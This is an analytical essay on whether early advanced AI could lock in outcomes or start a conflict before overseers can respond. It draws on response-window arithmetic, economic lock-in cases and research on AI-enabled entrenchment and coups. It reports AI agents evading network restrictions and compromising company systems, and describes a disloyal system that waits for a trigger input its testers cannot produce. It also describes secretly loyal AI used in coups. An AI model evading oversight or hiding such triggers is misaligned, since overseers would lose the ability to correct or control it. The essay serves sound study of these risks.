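# Whether early advanced AI could lock in outcomes or cause conflict before humans can respond

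## The claim and its four premises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual tasks at least as well as people can. Some researchers who study its risks worry about a short period around its arrival. They claim that the first very capable systems could permanently settle important matters, or start a severe conflict, before the people in charge could intervene or get much help from other AI systems they had reason to trust.

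The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems, briefly made the claim in September 2022, in the last of three posts by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni. *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) suggests that early AGI systems might lock in bad path dependencies or cause catastrophic conflict, leaving little time to use aligned AI assistants. A process is path-dependent when its later course depends on early events that could have gone otherwise. Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely.

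Clifton and colleagues were answering an objection to their own series, which defends technical research aimed specifically at conflict between AI systems. A critic might reply that this research can wait. If people will soon have highly capable assistants that try to do what they ask, the assistants could do the same research far faster, and today's researchers should work on something else. Clifton and colleagues agreed that people should now think harder about how to use such assistants and should put off any questions that can wait, but they doubted that all the research could be delayed.

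The claim was first offered as one of several reasons for a research programme, and it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast. The opening post, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, assumes without argument that the expected losses from such conflicts are large enough to be worth thinking about. It covers only unendorsed conflict, meaning conflict that arises from decisions none of the human principals would endorse on reflection. This excludes cases such as a general ordering an AI system to start an unjustified war, even though such an order might well lock in an outcome.

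### The people and systems involved

Definitions of AGI vary in strictness. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) assume that developers can build a system that does every task at least as well as any given person, without costing more. The claim about timing also covers early advanced AI, which falls somewhat short of this standard. These are the first systems to match skilled people at most important work, before clearly superhuman systems exist. Part of the worry is that they could do lasting damage before they were able to avoid it.

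In December 2026 the strongest AI models carry out long tasks with little supervision, often software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. These models do not yet match people at nearly everything, so AGI as defined above does not exist yet. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September the heads of the largest laboratories said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone.

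An overseer is a person or institution with the authority and means to check, correct or stop an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention, and intervention requires the opportunity, ability and resources to stop a system or change what it does. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control so that people have it only if they can act while intervention can still alter the outcome. By this definition, a committee that reads every log and can order any shutdown has no control if it always acts a day too late.

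An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its overseers want. Such a system can still judge badly. Suppose a port authority tells its AI system to keep costs down, and the system signs a twenty-year contract that the authority would have refused. The system may have been intent-aligned but wrong about what the authority wanted, and the contract is still binding. An aligned assistant is an intent-aligned system that people use to understand and solve the problems advanced AI creates.

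Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If it lasts decades, overseers can learn from one generation of systems before the next arrives, but if it lasts months, they may have to govern systems they have barely examined. Takeoff is multipolar when several rival companies or states go through it at the same time, and each has to worry about what its rivals' systems will do as well as its own.

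### Response time against the response window

The claim depends on two lengths of time, both measured from the first detectable sign of a problem. The response window, W, ends at the point of no return, after which no available response would change the outcome. The response time, R, is how long overseers need to deal with the problem. Overseers fail when R is greater than W.

R has parts. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe one possible sequence, in which people detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and intervene. If each step waits for the one before, then

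R = time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act.

An invented case illustrates the sum. Two countries share a river, and each has put an AI system in charge of its dams and of bargaining over water with the other country's system. At midnight (hour 0), one system makes a commitment (a binding decision to act in a set way later) to hold back water until the other side accepts a smaller share. The other system answers by committing to cut off electricity exports. The logs record both messages, so a detectable sign exists from hour 0. At hour 30, both commitments take effect and nobody can undo them.

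An engineer on the morning shift reads the log at hour 9. Analysts need 14 hours to establish that the messages amount to a standoff rather than routine scheduling. Ministers take 8 hours to agree on a response, and technicians take 3 hours to carry it out. The response is therefore complete at hour 34, four hours after the 30-hour window closed. The table adds three variations.

| Case | Notice | Understand | Decide | Act | Total | Result with a 30-hour window |
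|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special preparation | 9 | 14 | 8 | 3 | 34 | 4 hours late |
| An alarm on binding messages | 1 | 14 | 8 | 3 | 26 | 4 hours to spare |
| A trusted AI assistant analyses the logs | 9 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 22 | 8 hours to spare |
| The same assistant, but people spend 10 hours checking its analysis | 9 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 32 | 2 hours late |

A cheap alarm is enough here, and so is a good assistant, but only if people will act on its output. If the window is shortened to 6 hours, the response comes too late in every row, and no plausible improvement in analysis would help, because the ministers alone need 8 hours. A rule that neither system may send a binding message without a human signature would still work. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that automatic limits can act on a warning before anybody understands the underlying problem, and that some safeguards block a hazardous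 action without anyone having to detect a danger first. But the signature rule would slow every negotiation on the river, including the harmless ones, and each country would want to know that its neighbour had adopted it too.

If a problem gives no detectable sign before the point of no return, W is zero and only prevention can help. Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise hold that people have meaningful control over an irreversible decision only if they can prevent or constrain it beforehand.

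People can notice a problem well before they understand it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. People did stop the agents, so in this case they had enough time to respond. The episode is good evidence that understanding can take weeks, even at a company with every reason to watch closely, but much weaker evidence about how soon a harm could become irreversible.

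*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* contrasts industrial accidents, which unfold over hours or days, with AI malfunctions or coordinated misuse that could spread across connected networks in minutes. The damage may become irreversible much later than that, or never, because operators can often restore a crashed network from backups.

Overseers can also prepare to shorten the later steps, deciding and acting. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, expects a completely improvised response to an AI crisis to take too long, and recommends that international institutions keep draft agreements ready for particular situations. These drafts would not help a government notice a problem sooner, and using them would still take political will.

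### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument needs four premises:

- Premise 1: Early advanced AI could cause lock-in or a severe conflict.
- Premise 2: There are reasons why it might actually do so.
- Premise 3: The harm could pass its point of no return faster than people can respond.
- Premise 4: Aligned assistants would arrive too late to change this, or people would not use them in time.

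The premise about ability has serious support, but that support is weaker for early AI. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years. But they assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up such an institution, and they say the technology might take additional time to develop after AGI. Their case for lock-in is therefore stronger for mature AI than for the first systems. A severe conflict plausibly requires less, since destruction is easier than preserving an institution for that long.

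AI systems that are able to start a destructive conflict may still have good reasons to avoid one. Rival systems would usually both do better from a settlement, and an intent-aligned system has strong reason to consult its overseers before starting a fight. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that strategic pressure early in a multipolar takeoff could make it risky to adopt tools that help rivals cooperate, and that computational obstacles may prevent systems from proving their intentions to each other. Some systems might also acquire preferences, such as spite, that make them want to fight. An intent-aligned system could also misunderstand its overseers, and a catastrophe could leave them unable to correct it.

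The premise about speed depends on how R compares with W, which will vary from case to case. A treaty that hands authority to AI systems might take years to become irreversible, while a conflict between two automated militaries might become irreversible within an hour. Someone could reasonably accept the premise for conflict and reject it for most kinds of lock-in.

The premise about assistants is the one that bears directly on the 2022 dispute. The obvious reply is that the assistants and the dangerous systems would probably come from the same advances, so help would arrive at about the same time as the trouble. But people would also have to trust the help. DiGiovanni, who wrote the 2022 series with two others, has since returned to the question of what to delegate. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, he describes current models as mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about the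 bargaining methods he studies, even when he and his colleagues supply a good deal of context, though the models do help with some tasks. He says this evidence is anecdotal, and he expects that the set of useful tasks might grow quickly. Even then, he expects the bottleneck to be working out which tasks people can trust an AI to do reliably when nobody can quickly verify the result. In the river example, this is the difference between the last two rows of the table.

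The claim holds only if all four premises hold in the same case. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that, for catastrophic pathways in general, evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole. Even when each premise is plausible, the claim can be improbable. If the first premise has a probability of 70 per cent, and each later one has a probability of 70 per cent if the earlier ones hold, the probability that all four hold is about 24 per cent. The conditional probabilities need not be equal, though. A very fast takeoff would make it more likely both that people respond too slowly and that assistants come too late, so somebody who already accepts the premise about speed should probably assign a higher probability to the premise about assistants.

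### Possible, likely, and likely enough to prepare for

Much of the disagreement here is between people defending claims of different strength. Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that institutions capable of lock-in are feasible, and only briefly discuss how likely anyone is to build them. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* starts from a similarly modest claim, that people can in principle take actions with predictable path-dependent effects, and presents its proposals as possibilities, many of which may be misguided. The Center on Long-Term Risk set out to map the logically possible conflicts and expected people to disagree mainly about their probability and scale. Arguing that a scenario is improbable does not contradict any of these positions.

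*The Problem* makes the bolder claim that systems of human-level generality are "likely to quickly result in" superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities. Its evidence includes board games and protein structure prediction, in which AI spent little or no time at the level of the best professionals before far surpassing them. If that pattern holds generally, overseers would have very little time with merely human-level systems. But a game of Go has a definite winner and a program can play millions of games, and it is less clear how a system would get comparable practice at a task like maintaining peace. In any case, this evidence supports only the premise about speed, not the other three.

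A middle view is that the danger is likely enough to prepare for. DiGiovanni holds this view about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. He thinks advanced AI systems will probably adopt them without prompting, but that this is arguably not overwhelmingly likely, because early AI systems or the people working with them might rule them out by mistake. Because the stakes are so large, he thinks the remaining risk is worth working on now. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) takes a similar view of advanced AI and national security, treating significant uncertainty about the scenarios as a reason to raise policymakers' awareness and speed up responses.

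Preparation is worthwhile when p × r × L is greater than c, where p is the probability of the harm, r is the share of that probability that preparation would remove, L is the loss and c is the cost of preparing. With a 2 per cent chance of the harm and measures that remove a tenth of it, preparation is worth up to 0.2 per cent of the loss, which for a catastrophe is an enormous sum. We should be suspicious of the formula because a large enough L will justify almost anything, and because r can be negative, meaning that preparation makes the harm more likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that AI systems that have become better at cooperating might also collude better at people's expense, and DiGiovanni warns that attempts to keep bargaining options open could have large, harmful side effects. Anyone who defends the claim on these grounds therefore needs to justify their estimates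 of p and r, however large the loss.

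## What it means for an outcome to be locked in

Anyone estimating the probability of lock-in must first decide what counts as lock-in. Decades before AI researchers adopted the term, economists were arguing about it, mostly in connection with technologies that win a market early and then keep it.

### Increasing returns to adoption

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) considers two new technologies that compete to replace an old one, each becoming more useful as more people adopt it. It shows that chance events can lock an economy into one of them, and not necessarily the more efficient one. An earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), gives a simpler example. Cars arrive on an island with no rule about which side of the road to use. Once enough drivers happen to favour one side,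 the rest have good reason to join them. Nobody could have predicted the side from the drivers' preferences, and paying a few drivers a little to switch afterwards would not change it.

*Path Dependence*, Puffert's survey of the economic literature, gives a numerical example of Arthur's model. Half of the adopters prefer technology A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. With no earlier users, a person gets a payoff of 10 from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other. Each payoff rises by 1 for every ten people who have already adopted that technology. At first, everybody picks the technology they prefer. But once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, its larger following outweighs the 2-point difference in taste, so even people who prefer B choose A, and B never gains another user.

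The lead goes up or down by one with each new adopter, so it follows a random walk, which takes b² steps on average to get b steps from its starting point. If payoffs rise smoothly, a lead of 21 locks in the outcome, which takes 441 adopters on average. If payoffs rose twice as fast, a lead of 11 would be enough, and the average would fall to 121. Stronger feedback therefore leaves much less time to steer the outcome.

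Neither technology is better for everyone in this version, but Arthur also considered a case where one is. A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 for every ten adopters, while B's starts at only 4 but rises by 3 for every ten. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone after that, because B still has no users and its payoff stays at 4. After 90 adoptions, the next person gets 19 from A. They would have got 31 from B if the first 90 people had chosen it.

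### The dispute over the keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the famous example of lock-in. In 1880 the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and rival layouts were appearing. Touch typing came late in that decade, and from the start people adapted it to Remington's QWERTY machines. Offices then wanted machines that trained typists could use, and new typists wanted to learn the layout that offices had. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so manufacturers adopted QWERTY. David dates the lock-in to the mid-1890s, about forty years before August Dvorak patented his supposedly superior layout.

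David thought the market had settled on the wrong system, citing US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which switching to Dvorak's keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. According to *Typing Errors* (1996), their popular account in *Reason*, the Navy report they tracked down used the first and last test scores for typists retrained on Dvorak, but averages of the first four and last four tests for typists given extra practice on QWERTY. Averaging the first four scores was enough to cut the measured improvement on QWERTY by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, had reportedly run the experiment himself.

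A more careful government study in the 1950s retrained ten typists on Dvorak's layout. They needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speeds, and then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who trained on QWERTY.

This refutes the claim that a vastly better keyboard lost by bad luck, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that history determined which keyboard won. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed the mechanism David proposed, which was that early typing lessons were offered for only one layout. They argued that other manufacturers could have offered lessons too, but didn't show that any did. Puffert accepts that switching now would cost more than it gained, though he also cites an ergonomist's estimate that QWERTY is about 10 per cent less efficient than the alternatives.

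The newest work on the dispute, Galbraith and Kay's *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), questions whether the layout was an accident. The metal bars of early typewriters jammed when neighbouring bars rose in quick succession, and Galbraith and Kay argue that QWERTY was a near-optimal solution to this problem. In a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain, letters on neighbouring bars occurred consecutively 146 times with QWERTY, compared with 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. But a layout chosen for a good reason can still be path-dependent if it persists after that reason is gone. Galbraith and Kay suggest other reasons why QWERTY has lasted, including the speed of typing with alternate hands, and whether its survival is a case of path dependence remains an open question.

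Liebowitz and Margolis also argued on theoretical grounds that an inferior technology should survive only where replacing it would cost more than the switch was worth. If people can foresee that B will be better, the owner of B can sell it below cost to early adopters and recover the money later. Experiments by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan lend this some support. According to HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, their subjects never got stuck on an inferior platform, even when it had a substantial head start. Early adopters outside a laboratory usually know much less about what each option will eventually be worth. Puffert credits David with observing that lock-in is sometimes interesting precisely because it may happen before anybody knows those values. This point is the part of the economic debate closest to the claim about early AI.

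Britain's small coal wagons are a better example of a lasting bad outcome than the keyboard is. Puffert cites an estimate that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. But many wagons belonged to the collieries, and the railways would have saved little until they had replaced a large share of the wagons. The small wagons stayed in use until the government nationalised both industries after the Second World War. Another historian has defended the small wagons as efficient, so the size of the loss is disputed.

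Such cases make it credible that early events can determine later ones, even when everyone involved acts sensibly. They are poor evidence that any outcome can be made permanent. The oldest of Puffert's examples, the standard railway gauge, is a little over two hundred years old, and governments could change it if they were willing to pay.

### Competing definitions

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) describes lock-in as a situation in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues reject this definition because applying it requires specifying who has which options. For example, a government might build AI officials that do not want the constitution to change. Nothing would prevent the officials from changing it, but they never would. The definition does not specify whether their own wishes count as an obstacle, so it is unclear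 whether change is "possible" in this case.

Finnveden and colleagues instead define lock-in by uncertainty. Some feature of the long-run future is locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards. They judge this uncertainty from the view of an imagined observer who is extremely well informed and has watched millions of similar civilisations, but still has to treat things like the weather as random. If ordinary ignorance counted as uncertainty, a historian who found a revealing document could lock in the future just by reading it.

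Finnveden and colleagues are especially concerned about global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The lock-in need not last forever, but Finnveden and colleagues have in mind at least millions of years. They admit that their definition does not distinguish a society that rashly fixes its current opinions from one that would still listen to an argument but has thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

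The philosopher William MacAskill considers this the best definition available, but he prefers to avoid the term. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he objects that "a state that it cannot escape" leaves out some of the most important cases, in which powerful people could change society but choose not to. Defining lock-in as any state that probably persists does not work well either. A society might be stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, with no single state persisting. The United States or China might also come to dominate the world after the invention of superintelligence, and which of them had won could still matter a great deal even if the winner's system of government then changed completely several times.

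The definition based on uncertainty can handle these cases, but MacAskill points out that it sets no threshold for how much uncertainty must disappear. Lock-in then becomes just a large amount of path dependence. His own term covers effects that could easily not have happened, that will last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change the expected value of the future.

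I think he is right that there is no sharp boundary, which is awkward for anyone comparing response times with response windows.

If an outcome becomes locked in gradually, the chance to change it may not end at a single moment, and overseers who act late might still recover part of what they would otherwise have lost.

### The urn

A Pólya urn is a simple random process that shows how an outcome can settle by degrees. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it, adds another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. David used a generalised form of the process to describe typists choosing a keyboard.

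The share of red balls jumps around at first and then settles. Before the first draw, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which gives a variance of 1/12. If k of the first n draws are red, the final share has a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, and its variance is

(k + 1)(n − k + 1) / ((n + 2)²(n + 3)).

Every value of k from 0 to n is equally likely, so the average of (k + 1)(n − k + 1) is (n + 2)(n + 3)/6. The expected variance after n draws is therefore 1/(6(n + 2)).

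| Draws | Expected variance of the final share | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/12 | none |
| 1 | 1/18 | one third |
| 4 | 1/36 | two thirds |
| 10 | 1/72 | five sixths |
| 100 | 1/612 | about 98 per cent |

The first draw removes 26 times as much uncertainty as the eleventh, although the rules are the same for both. No draw ever makes a colour unavailable. If the first ten balls are all red, the next still has a 1 in 12 chance of being black, but the probability that black ends up with the larger share is only 1 in 2,048. An observer would call the red majority locked in, even though black could still overtake it.

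The simple urn can settle at any mixture of colours, but for markets with strong feedback, David cites a theorem by Arthur and others that one colour's share almost certainly approaches 100 per cent when increasing returns are unbounded.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI systems disempowering people. A single draw from the urn reduces the variance by the same proportion. That would be a remarkable drop for one century out of a possible million years or more, though two thirds of the variance would remain. The figure is his personal judgement, not the result of a model.

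The estimate is also an average that very different futures could produce. Events this century might have a one-in-three chance of settling everything and otherwise settle nothing, or they might be certain to narrow the range of likely outcomes somewhat. Overseers would have much more reason to hurry in the first case. The estimate does not show whether the change would take a week or seventy years.

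The variance of the future's value can even rise when an outcome locks in. Suppose that value could be anything from 0 to 100 with equal probability, and some event leaves only 0 and 100, each equally likely. The event rules out nearly all the possibilities but triples the variance. A particular event can do this even though the expected change in variance, averaged over everything that might happen, is never an increase.

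### Degrees of irreversibility

An outcome may last because nobody can reverse it, because reversing it would require too much sacrifice, or because the people who could reverse it never do. These possibilities call for different responses.

Extinction is a clear case of an outcome that its victims cannot reverse, whereas a railway gauge is usually just expensive to change. If switching costs C and would save g a year forever, it is worth doing when g/d is greater than C, where d is the discount rate. Puffert reports an estimate of $5 billion for converting Spain's railways to the standard gauge, so at a discount rate of 5 per cent, conversion would have to save more than $250 million a year. The cost of switching also tends to grow. By the time the value of a common standard became apparent, some regions with unusual gauges had built so much track that converting it was no longer cheap.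 In a case like this, the point of no return depends on how much overseers are willing to pay.

The formula is harder to apply to the coal wagons because g and C fell on different people, so a change can be worthwhile for a country even when no single company has enough reason to begin it.

Computer keyboard layouts come closer to being reversible but never reversed. Anyone can switch layouts in software with little effort beyond relearning to type, but few people do. Where the obstacle is a ruler's preferences, changing course may not take even that effort. A capable AI assistant that became available late might make an expensive conversion cheaper or show officials a good option they had overlooked, but it could only advise a ruler who did not want to change.

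### Four test cases

The definitions disagree about some fairly ordinary examples.

| Case | A state nobody can leave? | A sharp fall in long-run uncertainty? | Persistent path-dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Yes | Yes, about humanity's survival | Yes |
| A durable constitution with an amendment procedure | No | Yes for the features it reliably preserves | Only if its effects last for much of civilisation's lifetime |
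| A world dictator who could change course | No | Depends on how predictable the dictator is | Yes, according to MacAskill |
| Dependence on one software supplier | No | Usually not | Usually not |

A claim about lock-in has to specify which feature of the future it concerns. Human extinction, for example, would lock in the absence of humans without ruling out civilisation. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that, if most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe.

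A constitution may fix the procedure for changing laws while leaving the laws themselves open. Under the uncertainty definition, the procedure could be locked in even though tax policy would not be. Most constitutions have not lasted nearly long enough to qualify under either of the newer definitions, though AI systems that enforced a constitution might make it last that long.

A world dictatorship shows how those two definitions can differ. The dictator might later give up power or think carefully about how to use it, so a wide range of futures could remain possible. Forethought still treats the start of a world dictatorship as clearly path-dependent, because dictators often want to entrench themselves and don't have to listen to opposing arguments. If the dictator is capricious, a well-informed observer might find the long-run future no easier to predict than before. This would not be lock-in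 under the uncertainty definition, even though the expected value of the future could be much lower.

A tax office that runs entirely on one company's AI system has a familiar commercial problem, but that alone seems unlikely to determine the long-run future. In *Position*, Kim, Lee and colleagues use "AI lock-in" to mean something closer to this kind of dependence, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they lose skills and society becomes vulnerable if the systems fail. This is different from locking in a long-run outcome, but it could slow people's response to a problem. If nobody in the office can still assess taxes by hand, officials may hesitate to switch off a system they already know is faulty.

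Lock-in can also be good. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might want to protect some basic human rights for a very long time, and that some stability may be necessary to prevent anyone from locking in bad values later. They find it plausible that a good institution would resist all change except through a few processes that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. So to support the first premise of the claim about early AI, evidence has to show that AI could lock in something harmful, or something that people would have rejected if they had had longer to think about it.

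## How AI could make an early outcome permanent

Many rulers have wanted their regimes to last forever, but so far none has succeeded. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Finnveden and colleagues consider this history weak evidence about the future, because AGI could remove most of what used to bring regimes down. They argue that an institution could store its values without loss, delegate enforcement to AI, check its AI systems for drift, and suppress outside threats. The first capable systems might not be able to do all of this, and the ways lock-in could happen early look rather different.

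### Storing values without loss

An institution cannot pursue a goal for long if nobody remembers exactly what the goal was. Writing helps preserve goals, but only partly. The Bible still influences people, for example, but nobody can ask its writers about a new technology. An AI system could discuss hard cases at length with an institution's founders, and later officials could ask a saved copy of the system how the founders' principles apply to something new.

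Keeping several digital copies of a file also protects it from damage. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption between inspections, and the institution then restores every copy to whatever the majority contain. The chance of losing the original at an inspection is 1 in 100 with one copy, about 1 in 3,400 with three, and about 1 in 100,000 with five. If the copies are far apart, no single fire or earthquake can destroy them all. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but copies of one AI system all share any mistakes its designers made.

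Perfect storage would remove one source of ideological change, the death and succession of leaders. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of such change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power before old age would end their rule, so immortality alone would not help them much.

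### Delegating enforcement

Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order or join a coup. If AI systems that shared a regime's goals did all the essential work, the regime would no longer depend on people who might defect. A popular revolt could still happen, but Finnveden and colleagues think it would fail if the regime were powerful enough compared with its population.

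In Forethought's example, a dominant power could train an AI system to understand a constitution and give the system the goal of enforcing it. Every military and police robot would also obey the constitution, and would consult the central system when the text was unclear. Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify the goals of the other's systems. MacAskill adds that a regime able to design its citizens, most of whom might be digital, would not need to police them, because it could create people who liked the regime.

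All this requires AI that reliably does what the institution wants, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in needs only a relatively simple solution, because human-level systems would be enough and their values could differ slightly from their makers'. A dominant institution could also use slow and expensive methods of checking its AI, since it could ban competing systems. A group still fighting for dominance couldn't, because it would need AI that kept up with its rivals' AI and might have had little time to examine it.

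### Checking for drift

Error correction can stop a stored file from changing by accident, but it does not prevent changes that come from learning. An AI system that runs a country has to keep learning. New technologies have often changed people's values. The printing press helped Protestantism spread, and agriculture probably made people more willing to accept hierarchy.

Finnveden and colleagues propose going back repeatedly to the original system. Before an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies, give them the evidence in different orders, and compare their answers. If the answers depended on the order, the founding values would not have settled the question. Less experienced copies could also supervise more experienced ones, and the institution could often reset its working systems to a tested state. MacAskill compares consulting the original system with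 asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it.

A disloyal system might wait to act until it receives an input that it can recognise but its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a very large number, which are hard to find but easy to check. The institution could supervise its systems more closely whenever such an input appeared, or inspect their internal workings. If it was still worried, it could ban any inquiry that tended to unsettle the systems, even if that meant halting philosophy or technological progress. An incoherent set of values could then last for a very long time because the institution let nobody examine it.

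In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson objects that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly, and software decays even though people can copy it perfectly. This is a good reply to anyone who infers stability from immortality alone, but a weaker one to Finnveden and colleagues, because no firm or nation has been able to bring back its founders and consult them. Hanson also doubts that an AI system's values would stay separate from the rest of its thinking. Finnveden and colleagues share some of this uncertainty, and are less confident about alignment and drift than about storage or defence.

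### Suppressing outside threats

The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies invaded it. Outsiders can also weaken a regime without invading. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier.

AI does not remove foreign rivals by itself. Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and ask whether it could stay dominant. They think it could, because loyal AI systems could watch everyone else for signs of danger. Natural disasters would also be less of a threat, because an AI civilisation would not need crops and could store copies of everything important around the world.

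As an extreme case, they imagine one human-level AI system watching each person. In 2022, computing power probably similar to or greater than a human brain's rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, constant surveillance would cost $87,600 per person per year, or about $700 trillion for eight billion people, several times the world's annual output. Computing prices have fallen by a factor of somewhere between 6 and 300 per decade. A 300-fold fall would reduce the annual cost to about $2.3 trillion, and a sixfold fall would reduce it to about $117 trillion.

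An institution could probably manage with much less surveillance, because it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or leaving to settle space beyond its control. Still, the calculation suggests that the most thorough version of this plan would be too expensive for early AI unless much cheaper systems could do the monitoring.

Finnveden and colleagues claim that all this is feasible, but not that it is likely or would be possible as soon as AGI exists. They do think that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could do so by stagnating. They also think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with aliens.

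### Whether competition would undo it

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) identifies lock-in as one of the two weakest points in his argument that this century may be the most important in history. He calls his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says no in-depth technical report supports it. He thinks most of his argument would hold without lock-in, because people would still have only one chance to shape the transition to a world that humans no longer run.

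Technology could plausibly weaken most of the forces that have frustrated rulers, such as ageing, natural disasters and governments' limited ability to monitor people. Karnofsky is less sure that it could weaken competition between societies, because a government with complete control at home might still have to change to survive an attack from abroad.

He gives some reasons why this competition might end. A developer that was only a few months ahead might gain the equivalent of several centuries of technological progress and dominate everyone else. The major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. Only the first could easily happen soon after AGI arrives, and it requires an extremely fast takeoff, which Hanson doubts.

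If competition continues, nobody can be sure that their values will survive, but the long-run future might still be fairly predictable. Karnofsky suggests that military competition could fill the galaxy with beings that do little except seek resources, whatever anyone originally wanted. Hanson agrees that competition may eventually make values converge, but he expects this to happen much faster if people set up central powers to regulate competition. He warns that such powers could create the lock-in they were meant to prevent. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants overseers to respond quickly to AI, because an authority strong enough to stop every dangerous project might also be strong enough to entrench itself.

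### Seizure of power by a small group

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could allow one person or a small group to take over a country, including an established democracy. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company might train systems to be secretly loyal to her and then sell them to the army. Or a few officials might have exclusive access to the best AI for designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and use it to overpower everyone else.

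Early systems may be too unreliable for this. In 2026, some of OpenAI's agents got around restrictions the company had placed on them. Conspirators working in secret would usually be less able than OpenAI to test their systems. AI systems might also behave unpredictably in the unusual conditions of a coup.

But unreliable AI is a bigger obstacle to permanent rule than to a coup, because a coup takes much less time. If an AI force had a 1 per cent chance of a disastrous failure each day, it would have a 74 per cent chance of getting through a 30-day coup but less than a 3 per cent chance of getting through a year. Conspirators who gave AI systems control of weapons and removed the people who could stop those systems might also lose power to them. Finnveden and colleagues think that if people kept building more capable AI without solving alignment, misaligned AI would probably end up in charge,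 which would also be a lock-in.

### Turning short-term power into long-term power

Even if new rulers could not make their power permanent at once, they might hold it long enough to develop better methods. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A world government might entrench itself for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and use those 20 to secure another 40. The point of no return could therefore come before anyone had the technology for permanent rule. He thinks reaching escape velocity is probably already possible, because AGI may well arrive within the next few years or decades.

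The first steps toward lock-in might look reasonable. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AGI could speed up technological and social change so much that people lived through many wars and shifts of power in a single year. Leaders might then need much more stable institutions just to survive. Once they had set up surveillance or central enforcement of treaties, making those arrangements last longer might take little extra effort. They could also decide later which values to protect.

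Whether this leads to permanent power depends on how the risks change over time. Suppose the first period lasts 10 years, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and the regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in each period it reaches. It has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, and a 12 per cent chance of surviving twenty, or more than 10 million years, but it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk per period also halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent and so on, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

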